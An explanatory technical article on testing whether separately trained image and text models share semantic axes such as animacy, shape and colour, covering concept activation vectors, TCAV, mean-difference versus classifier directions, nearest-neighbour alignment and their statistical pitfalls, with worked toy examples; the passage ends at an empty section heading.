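# Testing whether two models share semantic axes, with concept activation vectors and nearest neighbours

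## What the two tests measure and what they are used to claim

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers compare these lists across networks to find out whether a network trained only on images and a network trained only on text organise the same things in the same way. Often they focus on one property by which items can be ordered or divided, such as shape, colour or animacy (whether something is a living thing or an object). Such a property is called a semantic axis. Researchers mostly use two tests. One looks for a direction in each network's numbers along which the property varies, and the other compares which items lie close together in each network. Both tests are simple to run, but their results are easy to over-interpret because "the two models share the concept of animacy" can mean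 at least four different things.

### From an input to a vector

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes numbers from the previous layer and outputs new numbers, called its activations. An image model starts from the brightness values of the pixels. A text model starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers from a table learned in training. A layer's m activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with m dimensions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write a layer as a function from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, where n is the number of values in the input. The space of these vectors is the model's representation space at that layer. In the language models that Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compressed for one of their experiments in *Where Does Alignment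 Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, this space has between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

Many image models produce a vector for every patch of the picture, and text models produce one for every token, so researchers have to choose how to get one vector per item. Herbst and colleagues take the image model's vector at a special summary position and average the text model's vectors over the caption. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) got one vector per concept by averaging the image model's vectors over many images of the concept and the language model's vectors over Wikipedia sentences containing the word. They used sentences because a language model may behave unpredictably on a word by itself.

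A toy case makes the geometry easier to follow. Here are two invented models with two coordinates each:

| Concept | Image model (animacy, fur) | Text model (animacy, affection in nearby words) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| snake | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| chair | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| teddy bear | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |

(Real coordinates come without labels, which is much of the difficulty.)

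The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ. For dog and teddy bear in the image model, it is (1)(−1) + (2)(2) = 3. Long vectors can have a large dot product even when their directions differ considerably, so researchers usually divide by the lengths to get the cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a · a) is the length of a. It runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Dog and teddy bear score 3/(√5 × √5) = 0.6, and dog and snake score −0.6. The ordinary distance between two points, the square root of the summed squared differences, also places dog closer to teddy bear (2) than to snake (4). When all vectors have length one, the two measures always rank neighbours identically, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

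All of this arithmetic is meaningful only within one space, not between two spaces that happen to have the same number of dimensions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) explains that you can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix without changing what the network computes, as long as you build the inverse into the layers that follow. The network's coordinates are therefore an accident of training. If the matrix is a rotation, every cosine inside the space stays the same, but a stretch can change them. Multiply the image model's first coordinate by 4, and dog becomes (4, 2), snake (4, −2) and teddy bear (−4, 2). The cosine of dog with snake is now 0.6 and with teddy bear −0.6, so dog's nearest neighbour changes from teddy bear to snake, although the network's output is the same for every input. The direction test gives the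 same result as before, because animals still have a positive first coordinate and objects a negative one. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) works out the general problem for deep linear networks, a simplified kind that can be solved exactly. It shows that these networks can have identical input-output behaviour but different internal representations, and that the differences affect both linear decoding and similarity analysis.

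### A direction and a count of neighbours

The direction test starts with the vectors that a model produces for labelled examples, such as animals and objects. A researcher fits a linear classifier to them, which is a flat boundary with the animals on one side and the objects on the other. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is a concept direction. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method for image models, named it a concept activation vector (CAV). The researcher can then score new items by their dot product or cosine with the direction. In the toy image model, the direction (1, 0) gives dog and snake a score of 1 and chair and teddy bear a score of −1. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation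 space. A direction on its own is weak evidence because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a random set of images also yields a CAV.

The neighbour test does not require anyone to label which items are animals. The researcher takes a list of items that exist in both modalities, such as photographs with their captions, and finds the k nearest photographs to each photograph in the image model and the k nearest captions to each caption in the text model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Since every comparison stays inside one space, the arbitrary coordinates don't affect the score unless a space has been stretched in a way that changes which items are nearest. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this general approach as measuring "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode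 Reality* (2026). With k = 1 the toy models score zero, because the image model pairs dog with teddy bear and snake with chair, while the text model pairs dog with snake and chair with teddy bear. Even a high score would not show which property made the items neighbours.

### Four claims of rising strength

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the question prominent. The hypothesis is that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that they come closer to it as they grow larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

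Their cross-modal evidence came from the neighbour test, on Wikipedia images and captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the best score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that meant strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half of the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half obviously wrong. Later tests by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, narrow what the evidence supports. Some of the quarrel comes from the word "shared", which covers all of the following:

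1. Each model encodes the property. In each space, taken alone, some direction separates animals from objects, including animals and objects that nobody used to find it.
2. Both models group the same items together. Items that are neighbours in one space are neighbours in the other.
3. A map fitted on some concepts carries the property's axis to others. A researcher fits a matrix that turns image vectors into text vectors, using a set of paired concepts, and animals outside that set then land on the animal side of the text space.
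4. Individual concepts match one to one. The vector for pictures of herons, once mapped, lands closer to the word "heron" than to "stork" or any other word.

The claims are ordered from least to most ambitious, but a later claim does not strictly entail every earlier one. For instance, a map could accurately match the animacy axis in one model to that in another even if items have different close neighbours in the two models.

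The toy case shows that claim 1 can be true of both models while claims 3 and 4 fail. In both spaces, animacy can be read perfectly from the sign of the first coordinate. Fitting a linear map on dog and chair gives two pairs of vectors, which completely determine the two-by-two matrix. This matrix fits both pairs exactly by swapping the coordinates, so (1, 2) goes to (2, 1) and (−1, −1) stays where it is. The swap also preserves all lengths and angles, so a researcher who allowed only rotations and reflections would get the same map.

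The map swaps the two concepts that were left out. It sends snake from (1, −2) to (−2, 1), where the text model has teddy bear, and it sends teddy bear to (2, −1), where the text model has snake. Both land on the wrong side of the animacy boundary.

The map went wrong because fur and animacy coincided in the two concepts used for fitting, so it matched fur in the image model to animacy in the text model. If it had been fitted on dog and snake, it would have doubled the first coordinate, halved the second, and placed both chair and teddy bear among the objects. Real studies fit on hundreds or thousands of concepts, which makes such a coincidence less likely, but their spaces also have thousands of dimensions, so one can still go unnoticed.

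A matrix that preserves the animacy boundary always exists, so finding one is not enough to support claim 3. Suppose u is the animacy direction in the image space, w is the animacy direction in the text space, and both boundaries pass through the origin. The matrix wuᵀ then sends every image vector x to (u · x)w, which lies on the animal side exactly when x does. But this matrix is built from the animacy labels, and it maps every vector onto a single line, discarding all other information. Claim 3 has content only because the map is fitted to paired concepts without animacy labels and tested on concepts left out of the fitting.

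Published results fall at different points on this scale. Koepke and colleagues illustrate the gap between claims 2 and 4 with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest image may show a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption may describe the same model of car in any pose. The two neighbours then belong to the same category but are different items within it.

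Murphy and Brostow come closer to claim 3. They fitted a rotation on one set of class names and used it to transfer vectors for other words from text-only language models into image classifiers trained without text. The transferred vectors raised the score of the right class above almost all others. However, these vectors represent changes to a layer that make a word or class more likely, not the activations themselves. Each vector also represents a single concept, so someone would still have to check that an axis such as animacy transfers too.

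Claim 4 is the hardest to support. Li and colleagues mapped averaged image vectors into a space of 79,059 words and names and checked whether the correct one was among the nearest. With the best pairs of models, it was among the nearest 100 for about 64% of held-out concepts, but among the nearest 10 for at most one in five. They take 10 neighbours to cover roughly the synonyms and grammatical forms of a word, and 100 to cover a coarse semantic class. For pictures of a royal palm, the nearest 100 included "royal palm" but also "palais", "palatinate" and "palmtop", which suggests that the neighbours partly reflect spelling.

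### Why animacy, shape and colour

These three properties make good test cases because an image model and a text model get information about each one from different kinds of input. If the two models still agree, the input format is less likely to explain the agreement than it would be for, for example, two image models trained on similar photographs.

Animacy is visible only indirectly, through features such as faces, fur and limbs. These usually accompany it, but a starfish has none of them and a teddy bear has all three. In text, animacy shows in what things can do, since normally only a living subject sneezes or regrets. Linguists call these restrictions selectional constraints. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that local grammatical and lexical cues are not enough to produce animacy-sensitive behaviour, so a model has to use the meaning of the context. Early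 word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector, captured animacy poorly. Later transformer language models respond to it even in stories where a normally inanimate thing is alive.

Images show shape directly, while text has to describe or imply it. Much about shape still seems to be learnable without sight. People blind from birth largely agree with sighted people about the shape, skin texture and size of animals, but much less about their colour. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) report this in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* and propose that the statistics of word use supply part of the knowledge. Touch is another possible source for people, but text models lack it. Huh and colleagues concede in a footnote that touch could convey the shapes in their example but not the colours, and that models whose inputs carry different information may be unable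 to converge fully.

Colour is the most purely visual of the three. Huh and colleagues found that language models and the co-occurrence of colours in small photographs both give roughly the layout of human colour perception, in which red, for example, lies nearer to orange than to blue. This result about relations among colours does not show whether a text model places bananas with lemons because both are yellow. There is reason to doubt that text models capture sensory properties in general. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that the models fell short on sensorimotor features.

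### Separate and joint training

None of the four claims is surprising for a model trained to satisfy them. OpenAI trained CLIP, an image-text model, on a very large number of captioned images, using an objective that pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the captions of other images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review of such comparisons, treats models of this kind as peripheral because paired supervision enforces alignment by design. Li and colleagues also tested CLIP but reported its results separately for the same reason. Evidence that alignment arises without being trained for has to come from models trained separately. The test still needs paired items, but those pairs play no part in the models' training.

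*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tested vision encoders on recognising object categories across pictures and text. This cross-modal transfer appeared in CLIP's deepest layers but stayed near the baseline in DINO and MAE, which were trained on images alone.

Joint training does not guarantee a high neighbour score. On two sets of captioned photographs, Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained pairs scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP or SigLIP 2, its successor in the same style, but lower than the newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. A plausible reason for CLIP's lower score is that its objective matches each image to its own caption and does not directly train the two sides to have the same neighbours. CLIP's score should therefore not be treated as the maximum for any pair of models.

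Models can also be "separately trained" to different degrees. Murphy and Brostow's image classifiers took in no text, but they learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had drawn up and named, and those categories carry some of the structure of language. In the study by Li and colleagues, ResNet models trained on such labels matched language models best, and MAE, trained to fill in missing patches of unlabelled images, matched them worst. The architectures also differ, so labels may not be the whole explanation, but a vision model trained without labels still gives the cleaner test. The language models need checking too, since some also take in images, including the Gemma-3 models with 4 billion or more parameters in Murphy and Brostow's set.

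## Computing a concept direction from examples

To compute a direction for animacy, a researcher needs vectors for some living things, vectors for a contrasting set, and a rule that derives one direction from the two sets. Each of these involves choices, and researchers who choose differently can get quite different directions for the same property in the same model. This matters even more when comparing two models, because a difference in method can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

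### Choosing the examples

The positive examples are items that have the property. Kim and colleagues let the user pick them freely, so they don't have to come from the model's training data or match any of its output classes. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples for three image networks and recommend using at least 60.

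The negative examples affect the direction as much as the positive ones do. Suppose an image model has one coordinate for animacy and one for being outdoors, and we compare the same animal photographs, which average (1, 1), with three sets of negatives. Random photographs average (−0.6, 0), so the difference between the two averages is (1.6, 1). Indoor furniture averages (−1, −1), which gives (2, 2), a direction that weights animacy and being outdoors equally. Cars and tractors average (−1, 1), which gives (2, 0), a direction that reflects only animacy.

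Random images are the easiest negatives to collect. They give a direction from the average picture towards the concept, although some will happen to contain an animal. A researcher can instead collect "absent" examples, which resemble the positives but lack the property. This takes more work but makes it less likely that a negative has the property by chance.

The negative examples can also come from a contrasting concept. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV. For example, a classifier trained to separate animals from tools gives a direction that scores a new item as closer to animals or to tools. Something that is neither, such as a cloud, also gets a score, but that score means little.

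*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the choice of negatives can substantially change what a CAV means in a skin-cancer task. For a comparison between modalities, it is safest to use the same items as negatives in both models, because random images and random sentences are different contrasts and nobody knows in advance how much they differ.

Labels for animacy, shape and colour usually come from people. In rating studies, participants give each word a number on a scale. In feature norms, they list the properties of each concept, and the researchers count how many people mention each property. Norms have gaps because few participants write that a dog is alive, for example, so a concept with a missing feature isn't necessarily a negative example.

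Both kinds of label usually describe the word, but an image model is given a particular photograph. The norms may list bananas as yellow when the photograph shows a green one. A researcher can discard such photographs or label the pictures separately. With separate labels, though, the image direction represents the colour in the picture, while the text direction represents the object's typical colour.

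### Layer and pooling

The best layer for computing a concept direction depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers for colours were accurate throughout an image network, while those for objects became more accurate in the later layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked textures by how early and how well a ResNet-50 network learned them. "Wave" ranked first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. If a researcher tests only the final layer of each model and finds no direction for a colour or texture, the information may have been easier to read in an earlier layer.

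A CAV is also specific to the layer it was fitted on. Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs from two layers consistent if adding the first at the earlier layer has the same effect on the later layer's activations as adding the second there directly. They report that CAVs don't meet this condition and recommend fitting them at several layers. A researcher comparing two models then has many pairs of layers to choose from, and should choose using examples left out of the final test.

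Kim and colleagues combined the vectors of each image into one by flattening convolutional layers, which means joining the values of every channel at every position end to end. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels at 49 positions, so flattening gives 100,352 numbers. The flattened vector preserves location, so a concept direction can encode where something appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues used this to fit separate directions for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. It is a nuisance when location isn't part of the concept. For example, photographers tend to put animals in the middle, so a direction for an animal can also encode central position.

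Averaging over the 49 positions leaves 2,048 numbers and discards the explicit record of where things were. It also blends the animal with its background, so a heron that covers 5 of the 49 positions makes up only about a tenth of the average.

Text poses the same problem. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in "a dog asleep on a chair" mixes the dog with the chair. The vector at the word "dog" avoids this, but in a language model that processes text from left to right, it cannot reflect "asleep", which comes later. The last token's vector can draw on the whole phrase, but training has shaped it for predicting the next token.

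### The classifier and its normal

With one vector a per item, the researcher fits a linear classifier

f(a) = w · a + b,

and predicts that the item has the concept when f(a) is above zero. At any two points p and q on the boundary, f is zero, so w · (p − q) = 0. The weight vector w is therefore the boundary's perpendicular, or classifier normal. Divided by its length and pointed towards the positive examples, it is the CAV.

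The direction also depends on the fitting method. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups, logistic regression models the probability that an item has the concept, and ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Whichever method they use, researchers should measure accuracy on held-out examples. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set.

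A classifier's only task is to separate the two groups, which is a different goal from describing how the groups differ. Here is an example small enough to solve by hand. A layer has two coordinates, and an item's activation is

(s + n + e₁, n + e₂).

The label s is +1 for items that have the concept and −1 for items that don't, and it affects only the first coordinate. The shared noise n has mean 0 and variance 1, and could be something unrelated to the concept, such as brightness. The separate noises e₁ and e₂ each have variance 0.1.

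The two groups average (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0) and points along (1, 0). For the classifier we also need the covariance of the noise, which is the same in both groups. As matrices, with rows separated by semicolons:

Σ = [1.1, 1; 1, 1.1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.21) × [1.1, −1; −1, 1.1].

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best linear classifier has the normal

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

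where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group averages. Statisticians call this Fisher's linear discriminant. Here it points along (1.1, −1). Its cosine with the mean difference is 1.1/√(1.1² + 1²) = 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees.

On its own, the second coordinate contains no information about the concept. The classifier gives it a large negative weight because subtracting it removes most of the shared noise from the first. The score along the classifier normal, (1.1, −1), is 1.1s + 0.1n + 1.1e₁ − e₂. Its signal is 1.1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.48. With equal groups, the sign of this score is right 98.9% of the time, compared with only 83% for the score along (1, 0), which is s + n + e₁. The classifier normal is therefore the better direction for telling whether an item has the concept.

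### The mean difference

Researchers also use concept directions for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. If we ignore the small noises, an item without the concept is at (−1 + n, n). Adding (2, 0) moves it to (1 + n, n), where an item with the concept and the same brightness would be.

Moving the first coordinate by the same amount along the classifier normal requires adding (2, −1.82), which also shifts the second coordinate as if the brightness had changed. In real items with the concept, the first coordinate exceeds the second by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45. In the steered item, the gap is 2.82, about four standard deviations above that average, so the network has probably never processed an activation like it.

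The classifier normal is also awkward for comparing directions. Suppose the first set of examples contains photographs and a second set contains drawings, in which brightness moves the second coordinate the other way. The mean difference is still along (1, 0), but the classifier normal is now along (1.1, 1). The cosine between the two normals is 0.21/2.21 = 0.095, so they are nearly at right angles, although the concept shifts the activations in the same way in both sets.

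Stretching a coordinate has a similar effect. If we multiply the first coordinate by 4, the mean difference still points along (1, 0), but the normal turns to (0.275, −1) and the cosine between them falls from 0.74 to 0.27. In general, when an invertible matrix A multiplies the activations, the mean difference d becomes Ad, and the normal w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, which keeps the score w · a the same. Mapping a direction from one space to another therefore requires knowing whether it is a mean difference or a normal.

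Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, built a method on this distinction and called it PatternCAV. For each coordinate, it measures how the activation changes with the concept label t:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t).

When t is 0 or 1, this is exactly μ₊ − μ₋. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, instead subtracts the average of all examples from the average of the positive ones:

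v ∝ μ₊ − μ_all.

With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, μ₊ − μ_all equals n₋/(n₊ + n₋) times (μ₊ − μ₋). PatternCAV and FastCAV therefore give the same direction on the same examples with yes-or-no labels, however the activations are distributed. The two vectors differ only in length, and FastCAV scales its vector to length one.

FastCAV puts the boundary between concept and random examples at the average of all examples, which is halfway between the two groups' averages when the groups are equally large. With 60 concept images and 600 random ones, the boundary would lie only one eleventh of the way from the random average to the concept average, and almost half of the random images could fall on the concept side.

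In controlled tests, Pahde and colleagues inserted the concept themselves, for example by printing a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions, so they could compute the true direction from the difference between the activations with and without the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the SVM normal was, but the SVM normal separated the groups better, as in the worked example.

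They then used the directions to retrain networks not to rely on the timestamp. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp region fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the mean difference, but only to 0.55 with the SVM normal. In ResNet-18, the choice of direction made almost no difference. Timestamps are unusual because they can be added to a photograph without changing anything else, which provides a true direction to check against. There is no such direction for animacy, since nobody can make a photographed dog inanimate and leave everything else as it was.

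Schmalwasser and colleagues compared mean-difference and SVM directions in seven large image networks, computing each direction from 60 natural images of a concept and 60 random ones. The average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across networks. The mean difference classified slightly better than the SVM in six of the seven, which seems to contradict the worked example. This is probably because the example assumes the noise covariance is known, whereas a classifier has to learn from 120 images how hundreds of thousands of coordinates vary together.

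Penalties on large weights also bring the normal closer to the mean difference. In the worked example, a ridge penalty of size λ adds λ to both diagonal entries of Σ, and the normal becomes (1.1 + λ, −1). Its cosine with the mean difference is 0.90 for λ = 1 and 0.996 for λ = 10. Two papers that both report "a linear probe" can therefore use very different vectors.

Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier normal for detecting a concept in an item, and the mean difference when the direction itself matters. This favours computing both when comparing semantic axes between models, using the normal to measure how well each model encodes the property and the mean difference as the axis to compare. Computing both doesn't remove the influence of a second property that differs on average between the positive and negative examples, as being outdoors did above, so both vectors can still be wrong.

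### Graded animacy and many-valued colour

People don't treat animacy as a strict yes-or-no matter. A dog seems more animate than a clam, and a clam more than an oak. A researcher can cut the ratings in two and fit a direction as before, but this treats the clam and the oak as being as different as the dog and a rock. The covariance formula for PatternCAV also works with the ratings themselves as t. Take four invented items:

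| Item | Animacy rating | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| rock | 1 | (0, 1) |
| oak | 3 | (1, 0) |
| clam | 5 | (3, 2) |
| dog | 7 | (4, 1) |

The ratings have a mean of 4 and a variance of 5. Their covariances with the two coordinates are 3.5 and 0.5, and dividing these by the variance gives the direction (0.7, 0.1). Each additional rating point therefore goes with an increase of 0.7 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. Splitting the items at a rating of 4 and subtracting the low group's mean from the high group's gives (3.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (3, 1). The second coordinate then has a third of the weight of the first rather than a seventh, because it happens to separate clam from oak, perhaps by encoding something about the sea.

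The graded version treats every step on the rating scale as equally large, which may not be true. It is also less well tested, because Pahde and colleagues used only binary labels and left other kinds to future work. A researcher who wants a readout rather than an axis can use ridge regression to predict the ratings from the activations, then check the predictions on new items.

Colour needs several directions. Kim and colleagues describe a relative CAV for three or more alternatives, such as textures, that uses examples of one as the positive set and examples of all the others as the negative set. For colour, this gives one direction for red against everything that is not red, another for green against everything that is not green, and so on.

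The mean-difference directions for a set of colours aren't independent. If each of k colours has the same number of examples, the directions add up to zero. If the colours' means are also equally far apart, every pair of directions has a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours. These negative cosines result from how the directions are computed, so finding them in both an image model and a text model doesn't show that the models represent colour similarly.

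Hue also has an order, but it is circular, with red between orange and purple, so a single straight axis has to break the circle somewhere. A researcher can give each item an angle θ on the colour wheel and fit two directions, one with cos θ as the label and one with sin θ. Together they span a plane that can hold the circle. Lightness and saturation each need their own label, and grey has no hue. Some aspects of shape, such as elongation, can be handled like animacy ratings, while categories such as round, square and star-shaped need the one-against-the-rest treatment.

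### How much the direction depends on the sample

The direction varies with the random images drawn. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images fixed, drew 30 sets of random images, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting CAVs. For the mean difference, the average was between 0.60 and 0.83, depending on the network. For the SVM, it was between 0.22 and 0.45, so two directions computed from the same concept images were typically more than 60 degrees apart. Some of this variation came from randomness in the SVM routine itself.

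Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) show in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild assumptions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They define this variance as the sum of the variances of the CAV's coordinates. For the mean difference, the result follows because the average of N independent vectors with covariance Σ has covariance Σ/N.

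They tested the rule with 10 to 300 random examples on images, tables and text, and on the image side of CLIP and of LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. The rule held approximately in every case, for both classifier normals and mean differences. The variance at a given N depended on the layer and on details of the fitting, so sixty examples may be more than enough for one model and far too few for another.

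The number of dimensions greatly affects the accuracy of the estimated direction. Suppose the worked example had 1,000 coordinates, each with noise of variance 1.1 and, for simplicity, no shared noise. The true mean difference would still have length 2. The total variance would be 1,100, so the average of 60 random examples would have a squared error of about 1,100/60 = 18, which is a distance of 4.3 from the true average. Even if we knew the concept average exactly, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be only about 2/√(4 + 18) = 0.43. With 6,000 random examples, it would rise to 0.98.

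In practice the concept average also comes from a sample, so the 1/N rule is less reassuring than it seems. Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept examples as fixed because they are harder to obtain than random images. With 60 concept examples in the 1,000-coordinate case, the concept average keeps its error of 18 however many random images we add, and the cosine with the true direction stays near 0.43. Adding random images makes the CAV reproducible, but only for those 60 examples. To learn about animals in general, a researcher also needs more animal images.

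### Whether a prediction uses the concept

An accurate classifier shows that a layer encodes a concept. The network may still ignore it. Kim and colleagues devised their CAVs for the further question of whether a class prediction depends on the concept, which they answer with a score called TCAV, for "testing with CAVs". Let h_k(a) be the network's score for class k as a function of the activations at the chosen layer, and let v be the CAV with length one. The sensitivity of input x is the directional derivative

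S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(a(x) + εv) − h_k(a(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v.

S(x) measures how fast the class score rises when the activations for input x move a little in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is above zero. If stripes raise the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score of stripes for zebras is 0.9. A TCAV score near 1 means that the concept consistently raises the class score, a score near 0 that it consistently lowers it, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

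The choice of vector also affects the measured sensitivity. Suppose a class score in the worked example equals the second coordinate, so that it depends on brightness and not on the concept. Its gradient is (0, 1) everywhere. The sensitivity is zero along the mean difference (1, 0), as it should be, but negative for every input along the classifier normal (1.1, −1). The resulting TCAV score of 0 would make the concept appear to count against the class.

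Pahde and colleagues compared the mean difference with classifier normals as concept directions, using synthetic birds whose class was determined by one body part alone. All the TCAV scores should therefore have been far from 0.5. Every score was 0 or 1 in all three networks with the mean difference, but only in ResNet-18 with classifier normals.

TCAV requires a model output to differentiate. An image classifier has class scores, and a language model has a score for each possible next token, but a vision model trained without labels often has neither. Wenkmann and Garreau used the similarity between a picture and the prompt "a photo of a zebra" as the output of CLIP. If a vision model has no such output, a researcher can still test whether it encodes animacy, but has to add a task to test whether animacy affects the task's output.

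Even with the right vector, the TCAV score can be unstable because it uses only the sign of each input's sensitivity. In the brightness example, one sample might give an estimated mean difference of (2.03, 0.01) and the next (1.98, −0.02). The directions are almost identical, but the sensitivity is positive for every input in the first case and negative for every input in the second, so the TCAV score changes from 1 to 0. Adding examples shrinks the second coordinate, but its sign stays just as random. Wenkmann and Garreau found the same pattern in real networks, where the variance of the CAVs kept falling as N grew, while that of the TCAV scores often levelled off. They attribute this to inputs whose true sensitivity is at or near zero.

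Kim and colleagues' remedy was to repeat the procedure with different random sets and average the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau endorse this, and recommend several runs with a moderate number of random examples each to get stable TCAV scores. To get a stable direction, they recommend a single run with as many random examples as possible.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the examples at all. They fit one CAV to everything and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

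score = average over x of Φ(κ S(x)/τ(x)).

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) over repeated samples of the CAV's training examples, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. An input still contributes almost 0 or 1 when its sensitivity S(x) is large in magnitude compared with τ(x), but contributes about a half when S(x) is close to zero.

The number κ sets the sharpness. As κ goes to infinity, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score. With κ = 1 and a neutral prior, each term is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s separate runs.

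The table uses the formulas in *α-TCAV* for a direct comparison in the simplest case, where all inputs share one gradient and sampling errors are normally distributed. In the table, a concept with a real effect has a true sensitivity twice its sampling error when one CAV uses all the examples.

| Method | Variance, no effect | Expected score, real effect |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one CAV | 0.25 | 0.98 |
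| Average of 5 runs, a fifth of the examples each | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.083 | 0.92 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.81 |

A variance of 0.25 is the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1. Averaging five runs cuts the variance to a fifth, but also pulls the score for a real effect towards 0.5, because each run has a noisier CAV. With κ = 0.5, a single α-TCAV fit gives the same expected score as the five runs, with about a third less variance.

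With κ = 1, the α-TCAV score of a concept that has no effect is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples there are, just like a p-value when the null hypothesis is true. A single score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a concept matters.

The advantage over repeated runs depends on knowing τ(x). This is easy to calculate for the mean difference before it is scaled to length one. The training examples are projected onto the gradient, and the variance of the projections is divided by the number of examples, separately for the positives and the negatives. τ(x) is the square root of the sum of the two results, and once it is known there is little reason to split the examples. For an SVM the sampling error is harder to calculate, and repeated runs remain the simplest way to see how much the score varies.

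## Checking that the direction stands for animacy, shape or colour

A classifier gives a direction even when the examples have nothing in common. If you randomly label half of 60 random photographs "animate" and fit a linear classifier to their activations in a layer with 1,000 coordinates, some flat boundary will almost certainly separate the two halves perfectly. This is because a flat boundary can divide n points in any way when there are at least n − 1 dimensions, barring coincidences in the points' positions. Perfect accuracy on the examples used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the direction stands for a concept. Good accuracy on new examples shows that the layer encodes something that differs between the groups, but that could be fur, a rounded outline or a grassy background rather than animacy.

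### Comparing with random concepts

Kim and colleagues filter out meaningless directions by repeating the fit, typically 500 times, with the same concept images but new random images each time. For each run, they compute a TCAV score, which is the share of a class's inputs for which moving along the direction raises the class score. They expect a meaningful concept to give consistent scores across runs, and they use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

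A meaningless concept can also give consistent results, because every run uses the same concept images. Suppose the concept images are 30 random photographs. Their average will be somewhat off-centre by chance, and all 500 directions will be skewed in that direction. As an invented example, suppose the choice of concept images shifts the score by a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.5, and the choice of negatives adds another 0.1 in each run. The average over 500 runs then has a standard error of 0.1/√500 = 0.0045. Kim and colleagues halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. If that makes it 0.025, any average more than 0.01 away from 0.5 passes, and so would about 92% of meaningless concepts. With more runs, even more would pass, because extra runs shrink the standard error but not the influence of the concept images.

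Nicolson and colleagues use a better baseline, CAVs that separate one random set from another. They compare the scores of 30 concept CAVs with those of the random CAVs, and count a concept as meaningful if a t-test on the two averages gives p below 0.01. With the same invented numbers and 30 independent random CAVs, about 42% of meaningless concepts would still pass, although the nominal rate is 1%. This happens because the t-test compares averages, and the average for one fixed set of images almost always differs a little from the average for many sets. It is better to compare the concept's score with the whole spread of scores that meaningless concepts produce.

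### The permutation test

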